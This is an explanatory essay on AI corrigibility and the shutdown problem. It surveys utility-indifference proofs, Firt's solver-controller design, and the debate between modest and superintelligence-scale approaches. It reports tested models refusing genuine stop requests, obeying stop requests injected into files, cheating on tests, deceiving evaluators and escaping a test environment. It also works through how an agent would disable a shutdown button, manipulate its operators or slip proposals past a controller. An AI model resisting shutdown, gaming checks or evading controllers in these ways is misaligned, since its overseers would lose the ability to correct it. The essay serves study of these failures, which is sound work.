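# Modest and comprehensive approaches to corrigibility: can solutions for near-term AI extend to superintelligence?

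## What corrigibility is, and the two ambitions for it

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wrote that anyone who found a bug in an AI system at the time could stop the system and change it, but they worried that later systems, as intelligent as humans or more so, might be able to interfere with attempts to shut them down.

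Researchers now test commercial models for one part of this property. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of half-finished programming jobs and noted what seven current models did next. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The rates of non-compliance were 0.8 and 3.6 percent on two benchmarks and 1.4 percent on a set of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for a single model on any of the three sets was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download. Some of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

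Developers can change the training, run the tests again and see whether these rates fall. Researchers disagree about whether reducing the rates to zero would teach developers anything about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. They also disagree about whether an approach has to work for superintelligence before it counts as a solution.

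### The four conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues did not try to define corrigibility completely. They listed four conditions that a corrigible system must meet at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
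4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, and any new agent it creates is corrigible too.

This is much more than obedience to a stop command. The tests by Biyani and colleagues bear mainly on condition 1, because they cover only how a system responds once a request has arrived. A system could score perfectly on them and still talk its operators out of sending a request, or hand its work to a second program that nobody can switch off. Condition 4 becomes more pressing once AI systems help design or train their successors.

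The word "programmers" is narrower than what most people now mean. The person or group whose correction the system is meant to accept is its principal, which may be a company or a user who wrote none of its code. A corrigible system accepts correction from its principal, not from just anyone who types an order. In a further experiment, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that the models read during a task, and gave the models no way to check where a request came from. Stopping was the wrong response to these hidden requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of the 32, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on only one, but without the signature check Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23 percent of the genuine requests on the same benchmark.

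### The shutdown problem

The four conditions are hard to study formally all at once, so much of the theoretical work addresses a smaller question, the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues chose it because switching a system off is a crude form of correction that still raises the difficulties of corrigibility in a simpler setting. They were not planning to install shutdown buttons in real machines.

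Soares and colleagues model an idealised agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent chooses the action that gives the highest average number, weighted by the probability of each outcome. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They found no function that met all five.

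Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out the trivial answer of a machine that does nothing and so never resists shutdown. This version does not explicitly cover the repair of safety measures or the agent's successors. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it with the four conditions of 2015 and then alters it again. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, defines the problem relative to stated circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage it.

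So a solution to the shutdown problem may leave much of corrigibility unsolved. How much depends on the formal definition, and Carey and Everitt offer one in *Human Control* (2023) that covers a good part of the broader property. They imagine a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Such a chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never decides to leave, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. To rule out both behaviours, their definition sets three requirements. The agent and any subagents must shut down whenever the human asks. The agent must keep the human "vigilant", so that the human asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. And stopping the agent must never leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline, which prevents the agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

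According to Carey and Everitt's own comparison, this definition covers conditions 1, 3 and 4 for shutdown, but only part of condition 2. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating the user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would still have no reason to stop it. Carey and Everitt also reported that none of the algorithms proposed by 2023 met all four conditions.

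Researchers use the term "corrigibility" loosely. Nayebi (2026), for example, defines corrigibility itself as meeting the five requirements of the shutdown problem. A claim to have achieved corrigibility can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which list of requirements the author uses.

### Why an agent with a fixed goal may resist shutdown

It is easy to program a simple machine to stop when someone presses a button. According to Soares and colleagues, the difficulty arises in systems with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code or persuading the programmers not to press the button. A small calculation shows why an agent might do one of these things.

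Take an agent with a fixed utility function on which completing its task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0. With probability 0.5, its operators will press the button before the task is complete. The agent can disable the button at a cost of 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it disables the button, it completes the task for certain and pays the cost:

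10 − 1 = 9.

An agent that maximises expected utility disables the shutdown button, as long as doing so means giving up less than 5 units of expected utility. Shutdown is bad for the agent only because it leaves the task undone, and the calculation includes no term for a fear of death.

The obvious repair is to give shutdown some value of its own, *s*. Leaving the button alone now yields 5 + 0.5*s*, while disabling it still yields 9, so the agent leaves the button alone when *s* is above 8. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the agent can sacrifice some of its ordinary goal to make a press less likely, there is a threshold for the value of shutdown below which the agent prefers to interfere. Their formula gives a threshold of 8 for the numbers used here.

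If *s* is too high, the agent has the opposite incentive and might do harm on purpose to make its operators switch it off. Suppose it can guarantee a press, again by losing 1 unit of utility. That yields *s* − 1, which beats leaving the button alone when *s* is above 12. With these numbers *s* has to lie between 8 and 12, and the range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1, the range is 9.8 to 10.2. A more capable agent would presumably lose less. *s* can also fall outside the required range during operation, because the value of the task may change. If the task turns out to be worth 20 and *s* is still 10, leaving the button alone yields 15 and disabling it yields 19.

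The reasoning about shutdown also applies to changes in an agent's goal. When programmers find a mistake in the goal and try to install a better one, the agent judges the change by its current goal, and by that standard the change usually makes things worse. Even if the agent understands that its programmers intended something else, it still chooses according to its current utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper on how to construct goals that let an AI accept updates, also starts from the observation that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes.

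All this assumes that the agent has a fixed utility function that gives no weight to its operators' wishes, knows about the button, and can reach it. But developers train present systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and is adjusted to receive more reward in future. The reward is a training signal and need not be the system's utility function. Training favours behaviour that scored well, but this does not determine what the trained system will try to bring about in new situations, or whether a utility function describes it at all.

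The calculation may also apply to some parts of a system and not to others, depending on the system's architecture, which includes its components, how developers train them, and which of them chooses the actions. In the simplest case, a single model decides on each step and carries it out. If a second program must approve every step first, an incentive for the model to disable the button need not determine what the whole system does.

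The main concern with superintelligence is the range of options open to the agent. Even weak search procedures find solutions that nobody foresaw. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A system far more intelligent than its makers could find ways around a shutdown mechanism that they never thought to block.

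### Two approaches that differ in scope

The modest approach seeks corrigibility first for systems built with known or near-future technology, and it does not claim that the solution covers superintelligence. The comprehensive approach seeks a form of corrigibility that holds at every level of capability, including superintelligence. Both can start from the same four conditions.

The post *paying the corrigibility tax*, on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, has modest scope. It tries out modifications to one system design and concludes that corrigibility might be straightforward to add to practical systems, though the result would be much less capable than the original, a loss the title calls a tax. The post argues that some of the principles seem practical for existing or near-future systems, even if they break down or lose a clear meaning in the limit of superintelligence. The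 philosopher Erez Firt's proposal, in which a controller checks the actions of a problem-solving component, also has modest scope.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) aims at the wider range. It describes a "corrigibility layer" that designers could add to any utility-maximising agent, however advanced, and presents as an advantage that the work requires no assumptions about the design details of future agents. The method still depends heavily on the kind of system, because the agent must be a utility maximiser.

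The distinction between modest and comprehensive approaches is better for classifying pieces of work than researchers. Thornley's 2024 theorems apply to any agent that meets a few innocuous-seeming conditions, including any superintelligence that meets them. Thornley also co-authored *ShutdownMod*, which measures how seven particular models behave in 2026. A single paper can also span both scopes. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself, then reports tests in small simulated grid environments and on language models given the method in their prompts.

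Someone who favours the comprehensive approach can welcome safer products now, and someone who favours the modest approach can admit that a general solution would be better. They part over how far success with present systems counts as progress towards correctable superintelligence. Four points are in dispute:

- Superintelligent systems might keep the architecture and training methods of present ones, or they might be so different that methods fitted to present systems no longer apply.
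- According to the theory of AI drives, tendencies such as self-preservation serve almost any goal and so should appear in almost any capable agent, but it is unclear whether the theory holds for systems that developers train in the present way.
- Good results in shutdown tests on present models could reflect something that persists as capability grows, or something that lasts only while the models are too weak to do otherwise.
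- If correctable systems can help to build correctable successors, nobody has to solve the problem for superintelligence in advance, provided that the property survives each step.

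## The case for starting with present and near-future systems

Erez Firt gives the modest approach a concrete design in *Addressing corrigibility in near-future AI systems* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024). The design is for systems that engineers could build with technology they already know or can already imagine. Firt puts corrigibility into the software architecture around the agent instead of looking for a utility function that would make the agent corrigible.

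### Why Firt leaves the utility function alone

Engineers already find it hard to write a utility function general enough for an AI agent. Firt adds that the more capable the agent, the less likely a complex function is to be right from the start, so someone will have to correct the agent later. Earlier researchers mostly tried to write acceptance of that correction into the utility function too, which makes people's ability to fix mistakes depend on the part of the system most likely to contain them.

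Assigning a fixed value to shutdown works only within a narrow range, and researchers have since tried more refined methods. One is utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's utilities so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt concluded that this does not fully incentivise corrigibility either.

Even if someone found a corrigible utility function, training might not produce a system that has it. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a trained system may become an optimiser with its own objective, which need not be corrigible even if the training objective is. The paper compares this with an older worry about utility indifference, that an agent indifferent to its own shutdown might still build other agents that are not.

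Both problems make it attractive to leave the trained component as it is and limit what it can do.

### Solvers and a controller

A system trained by reinforcement learning (RL) normally observes its situation, selects an action and carries it out. In Firt's design, the trained component becomes a solver that only proposes actions. A controller checks each proposal against the system's goals and restrictions, and the system acts on the proposals that pass. The controller can replace a solver that deviates from the goals or breaks a restriction. Firt describes this as moving agency from the RL agent to the system as a whole.

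If the solver is the agent from the previous section, which expected 9 from disabling its shutdown button and 5 from leaving it alone, it still ranks disabling the button first. But it can only submit proposals, and the controller rejects this one because the restrictions forbid interfering with the button. When the operators press the button, the system stops, without anyone having to find the right value for shutdown. The operators can also change the system's goals by editing those the controller holds. If the solver keeps proposing actions that suit the old goal, the controller replaces it with another solver.

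This works only if every route from the solver to the outside world passes through the controller. A solver that could write to the controller's files could approve its own proposals. Engineers can make that difficult by familiar means, such as running the two programs on separate machines, but it is harder to stop the solver from manipulating people through its proposals. If its job is to advise people, a persuasive case against pressing the button may look like ordinary advice. The controller then has to recognise manipulation, which the second of the four 2015 conditions forbids, and a list of prohibited actions is unlikely to be enough.

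The design better meets the fourth condition, on successors. A newly trained solver faces the same checks as the old one, so the principal's power to correct the system does not depend on what the old solver passes on. That protection would disappear if a solver helped design the next controller.

### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a failure that can be used to test the design. They had trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

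The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the CoastRunners failure as a case of reward shaping, giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent's reward is the change in a number assigned to its position. A boat that gains 3 points by moving forward would then lose 3 by moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing. The CoastRunners targets, however, gave points again on every lap.

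In a system of Firt's kind, this agent would be one solver, and the controller's goal would be to finish the race quickly, with restrictions on collisions and on driving the wrong way. Each left turn the solver proposes is harmless on its own, so the controller would need a record of the boat's path to detect the circling. It could, for example, reject any solver that has not reached a new part of the course for thirty seconds. The circling boat would fail that test, and the controller would switch to another solver, perhaps one trained to imitate human players. Clark and Amodei suggested imitation as a remedy, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course.

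An advantage of keeping the controller separate from the reward is that the controller can use a criterion that would be a poor training signal. An engineer who can write "finish the race" into the controller could presumably have written it into the reward, but a reward has to guide learning from the first attempts, and a beginner that almost never finishes learns very little from a reward for finishing. The controller only has to separate acceptable courses of action from unacceptable ones.

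CoastRunners is still an easy case. Everyone can see what a boat race is for, and as far as Clark and Amodei report, the agent did nothing to stop them from ending the game. The example suggests that a controller could notice a badly trained solver and replace it, but it gives no evidence about whether this would work on a solver that foresees the replacement and plans around it.

### Prosaic AI

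Firt's design would be useful for near-future products. But if superintelligence is the greater danger, researchers need another reason to work on systems like today's.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the broader problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for this approach in 2016. He used the term "prosaic AI" for systems that could match human behaviour using known learning methods and much more computing power and data, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 percent. Ten years later, the leading models are large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data, so his estimate looks cautious. But some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, expect the decisive advance to need a new architecture.

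Christiano's case rests partly on the claim that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on the details of future systems, so researchers could start at once. He also argued that the loss from guessing those details wrong was limited. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different solution, a researcher who picks one now has a one-in-four chance of being right. Waiting to find out which design wins would therefore make the work at most four times as productive. In general, the gain from waiting is at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design.

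The argument is stronger if powerful AI arrives soon. There will have been less time for new ideas, so the AI is more likely to be prosaic, and less time for safety research, so each hour of that research matters more. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. He added that if aligning prosaic AI is infeasible, people need to know this early, because they would then have to prevent a catastrophe by agreeing not to build certain systems.

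This argument supports only part of the modest approach. It favours work on known technology, but Christiano wanted solutions that would still work when that technology became superhuman, and he rejected the idea that researchers could leave that problem until it arose. He thought nobody had a method that was ready to use. A researcher could accept everything he wrote about prosaic AI and still find Firt's design inadequate, because it offers no guarantee for superhuman solvers.

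The other half of the case depends on a lower standard of success, which Christiano has also defended. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI defines success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. By Christiano's standard, people today do not have to solve the problem for every later generation.

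### Systems good enough to help with the rest

Jan Leike turned the idea of solving only the next step into a research plan when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the opening of his December 2022 post, in which he describes "a more modest goal" of aligning a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Humans may be unable to find a complete solution by themselves, in which case a first system that can help look for one is a better target.

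Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It could also work without access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew as long as some of its output was useful. These limits make the safety problem smaller, and they would suit a solver whose proposals first go to a controller or a human reader.

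Leike relies heavily on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that people can recognise a good alignment proposal more easily than they can invent one. He argued that if people could not recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they would be in trouble anyway, since they could not tell which human proposals to adopt. That is a fair point, but a human colleague who proposes a bad idea has usually made an honest mistake, while a system that was not corrigible might propose one because its flaws were hard to detect.

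Leike also acknowledged that the plan would make things worse if it caused AI capability to advance faster than safety. Much of the daily work in alignment research resembles other machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. But he argued that developers would probably automate machine-learning research anyway.

Some of the evidence since 2022 has been unfavourable. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become a much bigger part of training, and that early models trained heavily this way showed worrying signs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on test cases in programming, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. He still thought the problem increasingly looked solvable. But in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he said that researchers were working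 "on easy mode", because their models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people would be the crucial problem, and that nobody had yet seen how present methods would fare.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a limited goal on different grounds. He thinks human alignment researchers are most directly responsible for AI systems of intermediate capability, which could do a great deal of useful work, including work on making the next generation safe. If people can align these systems, they will have much more help with later ones.

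Carlsmith wrote his essay partly as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that present training methods produce strange, inhuman motivations which would lead to disaster in a more powerful system. Carlsmith accepts that the motivations may well be strange, and that a world optimised hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would have almost no value for people. But he thinks this matters mainly for a "sovereign" AI, one that people would trust to shape the future without further correction.

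A corrigible system only has to follow instructions and reject what Carlsmith calls options for rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. It can do that without sharing people's long-term goals. He compares this to image recognition, where a program can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, a system with alien motivations would be safe enough if it rejected every rogue option it actually encountered.

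The comparison is limited because misclassifying a few photographs is not a catastrophe. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a system that still had some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions did not cover. It might also pretend to be aligned, and nobody can test in advance how it would behave the first time it had a real chance to take over. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motivations to reject power, and says that if people have to do so with early generations, they should move quickly to something better. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term target than sovereign AI, but they expect the attempt to fail.

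Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment count each case of bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as evidence that the problem is hard, but learn nothing from the many cases of good behaviour. His complaint seems right for intermediate systems, which may resemble present ones fairly closely. The two approaches disagree about how much evidence the good cases provide about far more capable systems. Carlsmith disclosed that he was about to take a job at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself.

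Anthropic's own policy is similarly limited in time. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants its models to have. The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may openly disagree with an instruction and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape monitoring to prevent its principals from correcting, retraining or stopping it. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. The company says it expects to allow more autonomy as trust between people and AI systems grows.

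Unlike Firt, Anthropic is trying to train corrigibility into the model itself. Its constitution describes that aim, but the results can fall short, as when Fable 5 failed to stop in tests by Biyani and colleagues. A developer could combine the two methods, using a controller to catch cases where training has failed.

### Who guarantees the controller?

Firt's design moves the burden from the solver to the controller, so somebody has to show that the controller works. Engineers can read and thoroughly test a controller made of a few explicit rules. Such a controller would be adequate for a boat race but little use for judging a long computer program or a plan for a company, because nobody can write down in advance what a bad program or plan looks like.

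The alternative is to train a neural network to judge proposals, but that network can have the same problems as the solver. Clark and Amodei warned of this when they discussed learning a reward function from many similar games. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly conclude that the penalty is also small where the stakes are higher. A neural network that supplies the reward may also give high scores to strange inputs that correspond to no sensible goal. A trained controller could make both mistakes, and a solver that searches through many proposals is quite likely to find some that trigger them. If developers also train the solver on the controller's judgments, they reward it for finding such proposals.

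The threat of replacement may not help much. Suppose the controller wrongly approves a proposal to disable the shutdown button with probability *q*. The solver expects 9 if the proposal passes and 5 if it never makes one. Say first that a rejected solver is replaced and places no value on what its replacement achieves. Making the proposal is then worth 9*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 5/9, so even a mediocre controller deters it. But the solver's utility function may count the task as done whoever completes it. In that case a rejection costs the solver nothing, because the replacement can carry on and the expected value is still 5. Making the proposal is now worth

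9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 4*q*,

which is more than 5 for any *q* above zero. A solver of this kind has reason to try, however good the controller is. If each solver makes one attempt and the controller wrongly approves 1 percent of them, then over a hundred independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

Engineers could add a second controller to check the first, but the chain has to end with something that people can verify. This may be achievable for systems of limited ability. The controller can be less capable than the solver if bad proposals are easy to recognise, as they are for many tasks. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set a stricter standard for advanced machine learning, under which a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of some fact or its inability to devise a particular strategy. A controller that works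 only because no solver has yet found the gap in its rules fails that standard, though it may be good enough for the systems Firt has in mind.

Sometimes the controller will be unable to judge a proposal. It could reject every such proposal, but this is safe only where doing nothing is safe. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, cannot safely stop choosing actions. Rejection also discards the most original proposals, which may be the reason for using an advanced solver. If the controller instead approved any proposal that broke no known rule, it would no longer provide protection in the cases people understand least.

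The remaining option is to refer proposals to a human, which is slow. Suppose the solver makes one proposal a second, the controller refers one in a hundred, and a person needs five minutes to decide. A hundred proposals then take 100 seconds of computing and 300 seconds of waiting. A solver ten times as fast would only cut the total from 400 seconds to 310.

People also make mistakes, and they check less carefully as they come to trust a system. The writer Gwern makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, citing Stuart Armstrong's observation that an AI's summary of its own suggestion may leave out the drawback that matters most to people. Advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, shows how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to look for blunders. Later, the human players mainly chose among moves that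 the machine suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

### Will agents outcompete tools?

Gwern mainly argues against a simpler proposal, in which AI systems only answer questions and people act on the answers. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky reasoned that most software calculates the best action in one step and performs it in another, so programmers can leave out the second step. Firt's design depends on the same separation, but his system acts once the controller approves.

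Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can't more than double the program's overall speed, so competitors who remove the supervisor will win. He adds that users want results more than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise attributes the development of agents to what users want and what makes business sense.

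This pressure affects Firt's design less than it affects a pure tool, because an automatic controller can approve routine proposals in a fraction of a second and the customer still gets a system that acts. The pressure returns whenever the controller refers a decision to a person or mistakenly rejects a profitable plan. A company could then improve the controller, but loosening the rules would be cheaper.

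Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a question. He gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better when other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to only answer. It also addresses only performance, and an agent that performs better may be harder to correct.

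It is hard to decide which actions Firt's solver should be allowed to take. A solver that may not run a search, write a test program or gather data will be weak, but if it may do all this, it is already taking actions that the controller also has to check. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Even a component that only plans can raise the problem. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The most powerful of those resources may be the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act as an agent. A controller would have to recognise that such a plan gives the controller's job to the solver, even if each step looked efficient and broke no rule.

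However, large language models get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no action in the world. A developer could therefore leave most of the intelligence in a passive model and add a smaller component that acts under supervision. Whether this system would perform as well as an agent trained end to end is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which suggests that developers expect large gains from going beyond passive prediction.

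Gwern's argument is about which systems people will use. It does not show that a supervised system would be unsafe, and he allows that regulation, or fear of very bad outcomes, could slow the move to agents. In 2016, Christiano worried about how long such restraint would last. Everyone might agree to use only AI systems they could control, but each participant would gain an economic advantage by skimping on the agreement. If the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could quickly overtake the honest majority.

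## The case that a solution must hold for superintelligence

Even if every developer agreed to use only systems that people could control, researchers at MIRI would expect the arrangement to fail once one of those systems became superintelligent. They explain why in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong that reproduces parts of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their argument has four steps:

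1. Developers will make mistakes in an agent's goals, and corrigibility is the safeguard that lets them repair those mistakes.
2. The safeguard matters most once the agent is able to defeat it.
3. An agent in that position has options it never had in training or testing, and if it uses them, people may get no second attempt.
4. Success with weaker systems therefore does not establish that the safeguard will hold when people most need it.

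MIRI's researchers do not ask for certainty. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares adopts the same standard in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly.

### Mistaken goals and restrained agents

Anyone who expects developers to make mistakes can easily accept step 1. But a system might be safe without being corrigible. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed and do not share exactly the same values, yet they are not trying to wipe out humanity. An AI could be similar, but its developers would then have to give it acceptable goals without being able to correct them later, which is harder.

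People of roughly equal ability also keep one another in check. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume this rough equality. A legislature can supervise a central bank because the gap in expertise is limited. If the gap were radical, Rost argues, separate checks would start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to understand what the institution is doing. If three checks each miss 10 percent of harmful plans and fail independently, one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on reviewers who cannot follow the plan, the second and third add very little.

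This supports step 2. Soares and colleagues concluded from it in 2015 that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", which counts against designs like Firt's. Their example is an agent whose utility function penalizes deception. An agent with the wrong goal still benefits if its programmers believe the goal is right, so the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. Even if the search is likely to fail, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways to harm them.

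Making the agent uncertain about its goal may not help either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction and which learns by observation what satisfies them. It would be open to evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist if programmers tried to switch it off because they wanted it to stop drugging people. They object to the goal itself, and the agent is uncertain only about the means.

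Restraint is still useful when the agent is weak. If a controller catches a solver trying to disable the shutdown button, the operators learn something valuable about the solver. Someone who favours the modest approach can accept step 2 and reply that near-future systems mostly cannot defeat a well-built controller. The argument then depends on whether anyone can remove the incentive to resist before systems can defeat such a controller.

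### Utility indifference

The main attempt to remove it began with Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

The 2015 paper, which MIRI had already released in October 2014 according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), develops a version of this idea for the shutdown problem. The programmers have a utility function *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, *S*, that rewards a clean shutdown. The agent takes an action *a*, sees whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. Its combined utility function is

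*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody presses it.

The correction term is

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

Here E[*N* | no press; *a*] is the agent's expected value of *N* after action *a*, given that nobody presses the button. The first part of the correction compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects to gain or lose under *S*. The agent therefore expects the same utility with or without a press, so the value of each action is E[*N* | no press; *a*], however likely a press is.

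In the earlier example, an agent with a task worth 10 gave up 1 of that value to disable the button. With the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. Nobody has to find the right value for shutdown, because the correction changes with the value of the task.

The problem starts when the agent can build things. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose software that obeys the shutdown button takes a little longer to write, so the project is worth 9 instead of 10. Machinery that ignores the button keeps running after someone presses it, an outcome that has a value of −1,000 under *S*.

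| Agent's choice | *N* without a press | *S* after a press | Correction *f* | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that obeys the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Machinery that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent builds the machinery that ignores the button because 10 is more than 9 in both cases. Without the correction term, and with an even chance of a press, it would have chosen the obedient machinery, whose expected utility is 4.5 rather than −495. The correction term fully offsets the damage in the agent's calculation. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will choose the machinery that ignores the button however small the saving and however great the damage.

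Utility indifference therefore fails the fourth condition from 2015, on subsystems and successors. It fails the third for the same reason, since repairing a broken shutdown button usually takes resources and the agent assigns no value to the repair. It meets part of the first condition, because an agent that sees the button pressed will shut down if it still has the machinery to do so.

The second condition, which forbids manipulation, also fails in some cases. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But the agent could first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*N* | no press; *a*] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. If the agent could choose between a certain 9 and a 1 percent chance of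 10, it would take the gamble and arrange to be shut down if it lost. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after any bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article, describes some later attempts. One version assigns a fixed weight of 75 percent to the case where the button is not pressed. Suppose an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth. The agent would commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hit, and would then act as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25 percent. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent reason as if something outside the situation determined whether the button was pressed, so that linking the button to the asteroid would achieve nothing. Arbital's contributors suspected that such an agent might assign almost no probability to its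 actual world.

A commenter on the 2025 post claims that a known adjustment to Armstrong's idea fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals, and wonders why MIRI still presents the problem as open. Even if the claim is right, the programmers would need to specify *S*. An agent halfway through constructing a building would have to know whether to stop its machines immediately, which might endanger people nearby, or stay active long enough to make the site safe.

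### Is corrigibility "anti-natural"?

MIRI held workshops on the switching problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, these failures suggest that the real problem is even harder. If there were a natural kind of AI that let people correct it, one might expect to find a simple version of it in simple models.

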